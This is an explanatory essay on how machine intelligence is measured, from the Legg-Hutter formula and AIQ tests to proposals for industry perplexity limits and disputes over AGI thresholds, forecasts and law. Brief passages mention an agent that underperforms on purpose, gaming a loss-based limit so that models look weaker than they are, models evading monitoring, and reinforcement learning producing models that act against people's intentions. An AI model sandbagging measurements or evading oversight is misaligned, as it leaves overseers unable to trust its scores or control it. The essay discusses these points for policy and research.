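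Choosing a task distribution ν to suit a particular purpose makes the score more useful for that purpose, but it brings back the problem of who chooses the tasks. If ν contained little except chess, Deep Blue would count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter's set leaves no task out, although a strange enough reference machine can give negligible weight to a task that an agent does badly on.

As a compromise, Genewein and colleagues consider favouring tasks of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would destroy many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A softer version would keep every computable task but give the relevant ones more weight, and they note that one way to do this is to choose a different reference machine. The freedom to choose the machine makes the score subjective, but it would also let an evaluator adapt the score to human needs.

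Both versions are averages, so they also require scores to be comparable across tasks. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in the Legg-Hutter formula. Comparing scores is harder here than with exam marks, because the set contains every computable task, each with its own reward scale.

### Computing cost and earlier training

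The formula counts cycles of action and response but ignores the time and energy an agent uses in each cycle. An agent that needs a century and a power station's output to choose each action gets the same score as one that makes the same choices instantly on a phone.

Legg and Hutter deliberately excluded computing resources from their measure. They criticised W. D. Smith's rival definition for including only problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They argued that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough let them solve some harder problems too. Wang argues instead that coping with limited resources is part of what intelligence means, and Hibbard finds that argument convincing.

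Goertzel's *efficient pragmatic general intelligence* adjusts an agent's performance for the computing effort it spends on each goal. The adjustment has to be milder than dividing performance by effort, which can rank a crude agent above more capable ones. An agent that earns 0.8 with 100 units of computing would get 0.008, one that earns 0.6 with ten units would get 0.06, and a crude agent that earns 0.1 with one unit would get 0.1. Reporting performance and effort separately would avoid this problem but would not give a single ranking.

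Accounting for resource use also makes it harder to decide what the score describes. To study energy use, *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a weighted list of tasks. It treats measured intelligence as a property of an algorithm together with its hardware, so the same program could have different scores on two computers.

The formula also does not account for how an agent acquired its abilities. If two chess players finish practising before the test begins and are equally strong, chess adds the same amount to their scores, even if one played a hundred practice games and the other a hundred million. Chollet's 2019 definition would distinguish them, because it treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not its level of skill at any task.

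*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* explains why the difference between already having a skill and working out a new one matters. A system can solve a task either way, and the result may look the same. The Legg-Hutter score rewards fast learning during the test, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward along the way, but it cannot distinguish this from preparation beforehand. A finite number of environments determines nearly the whole score, so an agent could in principle prepare for each of them.

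Chollet's definition is hard to apply to a model trained on a large part of the internet, because an evaluator has to measure how much the model knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Hernández-Orallo observes that although Chollet drew on the same mathematics as Legg and Hutter, the ARC tests do not use the formal theory. People designed most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by human performance.

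Despite these objections, the Legg-Hutter order may still be right for some purposes. The compute an agent uses and its training history are irrelevant to what it can achieve with unlimited time. But the order may be badly wrong if we want to know which agent to run on a fixed amount of compute, or which will learn an unfamiliar job fastest.

### Reward, behaviour and understanding

Legg and Hutter express every goal as a reward that comes from the environment. They admit that this is artificial, because the universe doesn't provide rewards. The pain of touching a hot stove, for example, comes from the person's own body. But if agents had complete control over their rewards, the perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the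 agent, but they made this system part of the environment for simplicity.

Critics also thought it unrealistic that an environment's total reward can never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter replied that the limit would be part of the goal system rather than the world, and that discounting later rewards would be a simple way to impose it. This answers the philosophical objection, but the type of discounting can determine whether a hasty agent ranks above a patient one.

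The score also depends on what an agent is trying to do, not only on what it can do, and a separate goal system would not solve this problem. An agent like AIXI that deliberately minimises its reward understands its environments as well as AIXI does but gets the lowest possible score. A bored child who ignores a reasoning test may get a low mark without lacking ability. For an agent with its own aims, the score is at best a lower limit on what it could do if it wanted the reward.

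Other critics object that the measure depends only on behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine could have a high Legg-Hutter score. Legg and Hutter replied that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table, so long as it succeeds in a very wide range of environments.

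Legg and Hutter gave a similar answer to John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese produces convincing replies by following written rules. They argued that if understanding affects performance, the score already reflects it, and if it doesn't, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. They said the same about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

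This is a good defence of the definition, because a table with a high score would succeed in all those environments. It is a weaker defence of any actual test, because an evaluator can try only a limited number of environments, and a table could contain the right answers for those and nothing else. Looking at how an agent works would then help predict what it will do elsewhere, even if the definition of intelligence refers only to behaviour.

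### Objections that affect only precision

Some objections would leave the measure's ranking of agents mostly unchanged even if they were correct. One is that the universe may not be computable, in which case the measure would leave out the world we live in. Legg and Hutter answered that known physics gives no reason to think the universe is incomputable. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, researchers could extend the model of computation and redefine the measure. Even without that change, computable approximations of physics would still be extremely accurate in most situations, and an agent that coped with many computable environments would probably cope with the real one.

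Agents can sometimes be ranked without exact scores, so the impossibility of computing them is also less damaging than it sounds. Suppose that in the original four-environment world, an evaluator has tested only A and B, which carry three-quarters of the weight. The generalist has 0.3 points and the specialist has none. The remaining environments can add at most 0.25 to the specialist's score, so the generalist must finish ahead, although both final scores are still uncertain.

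The same method could settle some comparisons on a real universal machine. The evaluator could run short programs to find environments and a minimum weight for each. Because all the weights add up to no more than 1, these minimums would limit how much the unexamined environments could affect the scores. The evaluator would also have to estimate each agent's expected reward. If two agents' scores were close, the unexamined weight might never become small enough to show which agent scored higher.

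## Attempts to turn the measure into a practical test

In 2011 Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness built a test that real programs could take, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* (AIQ). *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* explains how they replaced the uncomputable parts of the Legg-Hutter formula with steps that a computer can carry out.

### Sampling random programs

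Legg and Veness avoided calculating the weights by choosing environments with random coin flips, which produce short programs more often than long ones. In the four-environment world, environment A has a 1-bit program, so coin flips produce it half the time. An evaluator who chose 1,000 environments this way would get about 500 copies of A, 250 of B and 125 each of C and D. The specialist would score 1 on about 125 of them and 0 on the rest, so its unweighted average would be about 0.125, the same as its exact score.

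The environments are programs in BF, a tiny language whose eight symbols move along a tape of cells, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth symbol that writes a random number, so that environments could involve chance. The test works like this:

1. Pick symbols at random until the end-of-program symbol comes up.
2. Delete pointless code, such as adding one and then subtracting it. Discard the program if it has no instruction to read or none to write.
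3. In each cycle, give the program the agent's latest and earlier actions. Treat its first output as the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its second as the observation.
4. Discard the program if any cycle takes more than 1,000 steps of computation.
5. After a fixed number of cycles, record the agent's reward. Then run the program again with every reward reversed, so that 40 becomes −40.
6. Repeat with thousands of programs and average the results.

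For example, the program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice. If the symbols run from 0 to 4, action 4 earns 100 and action 0 earns −100. A learner soon settles on 4, or on 0 when the rewards are reversed. A random agent averages zero over the normal and reversed runs of this and every other program, so its AIQ is zero.

The 1,000-step limit exists because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, but it is crude because it also removes environments that are merely slow. Legg and Veness dropped the rule that an environment's rewards may add up to at most 1, because they could not check whether a random program obeyed it. They also decided against discounting, which would have given the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has learned the most.

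### How the agents ranked

Legg and Veness tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in runs of 100,000 cycles.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Gives every action the same chance |
| Freq | Records the average reward for each action and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also uses each reward to correct its estimates for earlier actions |
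| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns to predict the environment from recent events and simulates possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter runs the learners scored lower, and only MC-AIXI changed rank. It learns slowly, so it ranks behind simpler agents in a short test, just as the patient agent trails the hasty one for the first 640 cycles. When they let MC-AIXI run more simulations before each action, its score rose consistently.

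The ranking is modest evidence for the measure. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, which has the highest Legg-Hutter score by construction, so MC-AIXI's first place mainly shows that a rough approximation preserves the order. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

Legg and Veness also varied the reference machine by changing the number of symbols, swapping the order of reward and observation, and allowing more computation per cycle. The results stayed much the same, but all these machines were versions of BF. Hibbard's objection concerned machines built to favour one environment, and small changes to a reasonable machine do not address it. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though they find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first machine they tried.

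In 2018 Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments. The four simpler learners scored about the same as before, but MC-AIXI's results differed. He also found that changing the number of available actions had some effect on the results, an effect that Legg and Veness had not found.

### Problems with the sample

Many random programs make poor test questions. Among 200,000 valid programs, almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness found environments with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

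Halving the error of random sampling also takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness therefore sorted programs into groups by length and other simple features, and took more samples from the groups where results varied most. They then weighted each group's average result by how often random sampling would have drawn from that group. This made the test about four times as efficient. For HLQ(λ), it cut the share of very short programs in the sample from almost 40% to 20% without reducing their weight in the score. They also compared agents on the same set of programs, so that no agent could score higher by getting an easier set.

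Cost would be a serious obstacle to testing a large language model with the original settings. Most of the agents faced 10,000 programs, and running each program for 100,000 cycles would take a billion actions. If each action cost a tenth of a cent, one test would cost $1 million. Shorter runs would cost less but would again penalise slow learners.

### The anytime test and a comparison with people

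José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a different design in 2010. Their "anytime" intelligence test is meant to suit any human or machine, whatever its speed or ability. The evaluator can stop the test at any moment and still get a score, though longer tests give more reliable scores. The test adapts the complexity of its environments to the examinee's performance, so that little time is wasted on tasks that are far too hard or too easy. They also suggested that a random agent should score zero, a baseline that Legg and Veness adopted.

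In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, tested a simplified version by giving the same exercises to people and to Q-learning, the simple method behind Q(0). Each exercise was a small world with three, six or nine states, and a random rule determined which state each action led to. A reward and a punishment moved through the states along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each world's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program.

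The people did no better than Q-learning, a short program that fills in a table. Hardly anyone would consider such a program as intelligent as a person, so the result is better evidence about the exercises than about intelligence. Legg and Veness suspected that the worlds had simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. The program can easily record nine states in its table, whereas a person has to remember arbitrary connections that resemble nothing in ordinary life.

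This is only partly an argument against the Legg-Hutter measure, which gives more weight to environments with short descriptions but does not limit them to nine states. By design, though, the measure gives no credit for knowing about gravity, language or other people unless that knowledge helps in its environments. Legg and Hutter had suggested that some learning algorithms might match people on their scale, and the experiment makes that more plausible.

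### Prediction as compression

A simpler kind of test involves only predictions, not actions. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado created the C-test, whose questions are sequences of symbols produced by short programs. They calculated the complexity of each sequence, which Legg and Veness never did for their environments. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, calculating the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

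In the KoLMogorov Test, a more recent descendant by Ori Yoran and colleagues (2025), a language model tries to write the shortest program that reproduces a given sequence of text, sound, DNA or synthetic data. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did badly on it, but both date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current models.

Better predictions make smaller compressed files. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, an efficient code can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with a probability of 1/8 takes three.

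Language models predict *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

log-loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-loss)

AI developers also call the log-loss "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity". Suppose two models predict the same four tokens.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
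| Probabilities given to the four tokens | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.8, 0.2 |
| Log-loss | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 2.66 |
| Bits needed to store the tokens | 6.6 | 5.6 |

The first model is on average as uncertain as a choice between 3.16 equally likely tokens. The second gives the last token twice the probability, so that token takes one bit fewer to encode. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a single token with a probability near zero can raise it sharply.

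Solomonoff's theory shows how good prediction can be in principle. His mixture of all programs gives a computable source of complexity K a weight of about 2^(−K), so it gives any data at least about 2^(−K) times the probability that the true source gives it. In logarithms, this means the mixture needs at most about K more bits to store the data than a predictor that knew the source from the start. If K is 10,000 bits, that is at most 0.01 extra bits per symbol over a million symbols. AIXI is this predictor with planning added, which gives a theoretical reason to treat good prediction as a sign of general ability.

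### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from *pretraining*, the first stage of training, which trains a compressor on an enormous amount of data. Pachocki wanted developers to use perplexity to compare their models and as a basis for shared safety standards.

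OpenAI also published its own figures. According to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they show how 13 models scored, after pretraining, on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data. The table uses values reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column assumes natural logarithms, as in the formula above.

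| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. According to Cotra and Denain, it has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

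Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman also called for limits on how intelligent AI may become, and for safeguards to be required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

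Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a measure because it also reflects improvements in method. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run. A limit at that level would have allowed all of those models, including some that were the most capable of their time.

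### Anthropic's figures and objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

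Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection to using loss as a limit is that it ignores the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code and do other tasks. The evidence comes from four OpenAI models. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) gives their losses.

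| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but the capability score rose from 130 to 140.

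Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This measure would show almost none of the progress made in that period.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used reasoning models that anyone can download to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else.

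Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million instead of one half. Its average loss rises by 0.13. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then measure 0.89, close to GPT-4's loss, but would still be just as good at almost everything else.

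Honest comparisons between companies are also difficult, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models compress a passage equally well but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, a loss of 1.00 per token for the first corresponds to 0.80 for the second. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would largely solve this if everyone used the same test data.

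The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that his essay acknowledges, including the neglect of progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development.

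### Perplexity compared with the Legg-Hutter score

Perplexity and the Legg-Hutter score are both averages that do not depend on a human baseline. A system does better on both by finding regularities. Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal for perplexity and half of the ideal agent for the Legg-Hutter score.

The Legg-Hutter measure averages over all computable environments, while perplexity averages over one collection of data and weights each kind of text by its share of that collection. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's test data was code, so the choice of data again raises the question of who picks the tasks.

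Perplexity also involves no actions or rewards. A model predicting a beginner's chess moves should expect blunders that it should avoid when playing. Legg and Veness similarly considered the C-test incomplete because an agent that only predicts never has to explore. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its actions, which helps explain how o3 could be far more capable than GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss.

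An average over tokens can also hide a peak. Suppose a proof is 10,000 tokens long and depends on one clever step, and a new model gives that step a probability of 90% instead of 10%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. The new model may be able to prove a theorem that the old one could not, yet their perplexities would be almost identical. A model that finds such steps probably predicts many other tokens better too, which may be why the loss has fallen as mathematical ability has risen. But the loss cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear, and Pachocki says he does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70.

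Kaplan would therefore track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first is a broad average, while the other two are scores in single domains.

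## Why exact thresholds are hard to draw, and what follows for forecasts and laws

The usual descriptions of AGI and ASI use words such as "most" and "virtually all" rather than a numerical threshold, such as a limit on perplexity. To judge whether a particular system qualifies, someone has to decide what counts as a cognitive task, how many tasks are enough, and how much time, money and equipment the system may use. Aguilera Briones calls these choices hidden parameters.

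Preparing a tax return is clearly a cognitive task and carrying bricks clearly isn't, but many jobs fall in between. Driving takes little strength but a lot of perception and judgment, and a nurse makes medical decisions while lifting a patient. Words for quantity are also vague. "Most" could mean anything above half, and "virtually all" might allow fifty failures in a thousand tasks or only five.

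These choices multiply. Suppose an invented system reaches the human level on the following shares of tasks.

| Task list | Working unaided | With tools and a large computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| Desk tasks only | 82% | 93% |
| Desk tasks plus driving, nursing and similar work | 68% | 77% |

If "most" means more than half, the system is an AGI in all four cases. It qualifies in three of them if "most" means 75%, in one if it means 90%, and in none if it means 95%. The four cases and four thresholds give 16 precise definitions, and the system meets eight of them. All 16 are defensible readings of the same sentence. More testing would not settle whether the system is an AGI, because the table already contains every relevant fact about it.

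### Clear cases without a clear line

An ancient Greek puzzle explains why no particular line feels right. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears that no amount of sand is ever a heap. Philosophers call this the *sorites* paradox, from the Greek word for heap. With a list of 1,000 tasks, the version for AGI goes like this:

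1. A system that has mastered none of the tasks is not an AGI.
2. If a system that has mastered n tasks is not an AGI, mastering one more does not make it one.
3. Therefore a system that has mastered all 1,000 tasks is not an AGI.

The argument also works backwards. If mastering all 1,000 tasks makes a system an AGI, and losing the ability to do one task never changes that, then a system that can do nothing is also an AGI. Both conclusions are absurd, so a single task must sometimes make the difference, although nobody can say which one.

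The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries, but that we cannot know where they lie. Kit Fine's answer is more useful here. He proposed that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Each precise definition of AGI has a cutoff, perhaps at 700 tasks or at 900, so the second step is false on every definition. But no single number is the cutoff on all of them, which is why nobody can find the decisive task. On this view, the system in the table is a borderline case.

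In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving up from Los Angeles could not name the metre of road where the Bay Area begins, but once parked in the middle of Oakland, they have obviously arrived, wherever the exact boundary lies.

A vague concept is different from an empty one. "AGI" would be empty if the people who use it agreed on no cases, or if no evidence could count for or against applying it. Nearly everyone agrees that a pocket calculator and AlphaGo are not AGIs. Almost every definition would include a system that could do every desk job, learn new ones as quickly as people do, and withstand months of Legg's adversarial search for failures.

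The comparison with driving understates the problem. The disputed edge of the Bay Area is perhaps an hour's drive wide, whereas the disputed region for AGI already includes several years of models. As Musser observes, AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

People also disagree about what counts as AGI, whereas drivers to the Bay Area agree on their destination. Someone who cares about paid work and someone who cares about efficient learning measure progress differently, and a system can be far along by one measure and barely started by the other. Aguilera Briones borrows the term "essentially contested concepts" from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who used it for words such as "art" and "democracy" that both describe a thing and praise it. People go on disputing such words even when they agree on the facts. Intelligence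 has several of the features Gallie listed, which is a reason to expect that better models alone will not end the argument.

### GPT-6 Astra under several tests

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how hard it is to draw an exact threshold for AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing, shortly before suggesting that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus answered Huang's three-word announcement within hours, calling it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

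A few days later the AGI Society, an organisation for researchers in the field, tried to compare the claims with the evidence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and finds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The society therefore checked Astra's results against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Many of these tests had never been run on Astra, and for some the only evidence came from earlier GPT models.

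The most informative results come from ARC-AGI-3, the collection of small games without instructions. ARC Prize ran Astra on it in two ways. Under the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal software and has to decide which notes to carry forward. Astra's best score under this setup was 62.7%. With the provider adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long records of its work. Astra's best score with the adapter was 99.9%.

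The company's setting for how much the model should reason mattered as well, but only under the standard setup:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model thus scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% on the same set of games. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so in this case a limit on cost would not have favoured the lower score. ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies, and the adapter as a way to show what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. A definition of AGI that refers only to what "a system" can do doesn't specify which setup to use. The adapter is probably closer to how people will use the model, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI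 should manage without it.

It is also hard to set a threshold for efficiency. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra already does better than people on number of moves, because with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Whether it does better on cost depends on how we price the human. ARC Prize paid its volunteers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for each one they finished. The energy their brains used per game would cost about 0.067 cents as electricity. The payment per attempt is about 19,000 times that amount.

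The society also included a much harder standard. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus wrote in a post on Astra, reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. One task is to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. The enormous Lean proofs of the following months make that task look much closer to done than it did in September. Another task is to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence more than AGI.

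| Standard | Evidence on Astra in September 2026 | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Results from earlier GPT models | Probably |
| Lovelace Test: originate something the designers cannot account for | Results from earlier GPT models | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter | 99.9% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup | 62.7% | No, since people can solve every game |
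| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | No known success | No |

Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived but was barely competent, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. In ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh said that the test measures a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

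The society also asked where one system ends and another begins, which definitions rarely address. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can do but weaker evidence of what Astra can do, because adding up the best results of several models describes a system that nobody can use.

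### How the wording moves a forecast

If experts cannot agree whether a model they have already used is an AGI, their dates for AGI's arrival will differ too. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives a panel's estimates of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting events.

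Put side by side, the figures look like a disagreement of twenty years. Much of it comes from the questions:

| | Legg | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| People to match or beat | Typical people | Professionals at the 90th percentile |
| Range | The cognitive things people can typically do | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Form of the answer | Probability by a date | Median date, assuming it happens this century |
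| When asked | November 2026 | April and May 2026, before Astra |

Because the second question covers every occupation, its date depends on the last one to be overtaken. Suppose there are 300 occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of having overtaken each one by some year. If the chances were independent, the probability that AI had overtaken all 300 would be only about 5%. Real occupations share many skills, so the true probability would be higher, but a few occupations could still delay the date by years.

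I would be a mistake to put the whole gap down to wording, though.

A gap of more than two decades between a machine that can do whatever ordinary people can do and one that outperforms good professionals at desk work would require an unusual slowdown. As Genewein and colleagues argue, the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. Someone who accepted both the panel's figure and Legg's would have to believe that progress will stall after minimal AGI, or that AI will take a very long time to master a few occupations. More likely, the panel and Legg also disagree about the pace of AI.

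A survey that Aguilera Briones cites gives cleaner evidence that wording matters. AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap therefore reflects almost entirely how the researchers responded to the wording.

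Forecasting sites try to avoid this by writing exact conditions. A long-running question on Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask it;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using suitable robotic equipment;
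- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt;
- answer exam questions in 57 subjects with an average accuracy of at least 90% and at least 75% in every subject.

The last condition requires both a minimum average and a minimum score in each subject. A system that scored 97% in 50 subjects and 40% in the other seven would average exactly 90% and still fail. The list as a whole also works as a minimum, because excellent programming cannot make up for a badly built car. The car requirement also makes the question partly a forecast about robotics, which the Levels of AGI framework deliberately leaves out. Yet people who quote the Metaculus date as the date of AGI are often arguing about language models.

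An average and a minimum can be far apart. Suppose a system takes tests in five subjects. It scores 90 in four of them and gains two points a year in each until it reaches 100. It scores 45 in the fifth, and forecasters disagree about how fast that score will rise.

| Yearly gain in the fifth subject | Average reaches 90 | Every subject reaches 75 | Every subject reaches 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Year 5 | Year 15 | Year 23 |
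| 3 points | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| 4 points | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 |

In the table's middle row, two forecasters who agree on every score in every year still give dates five years apart if one defines AGI as an average of 90 and the other as a minimum of 75. If the minimum is 90, the dates are ten years apart. Forecasts based on a minimum are also more sensitive to assumptions about a single subject. Changing the fifth subject's gain from four points to two moves the date for the average by one year and the date for the 75-point minimum by seven. If AGI requires every ability, its forecast date depends mostly on the slowest one, which is usually the one people know least about.

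### Where the law needs a yes or no

A criminal court has to convict or acquit, while a forecaster can give a probability and a researcher can call a system borderline. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

Descriptions of the Sanders bill's central definition differ in important ways. In an earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define it as covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most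 domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, shortens this to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

Matching people across a broad range of tasks is close to what most researchers call AGI. Genewein and colleagues set the level for ASI far higher, above tens of thousands of coordinated experts. A model that matched the median adult at most desk work might be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under Stan's. The phrase about easy modification widens the summary's definition further. For example, moving Astra from the standard setup to the provider adapter was a modest software change that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points.

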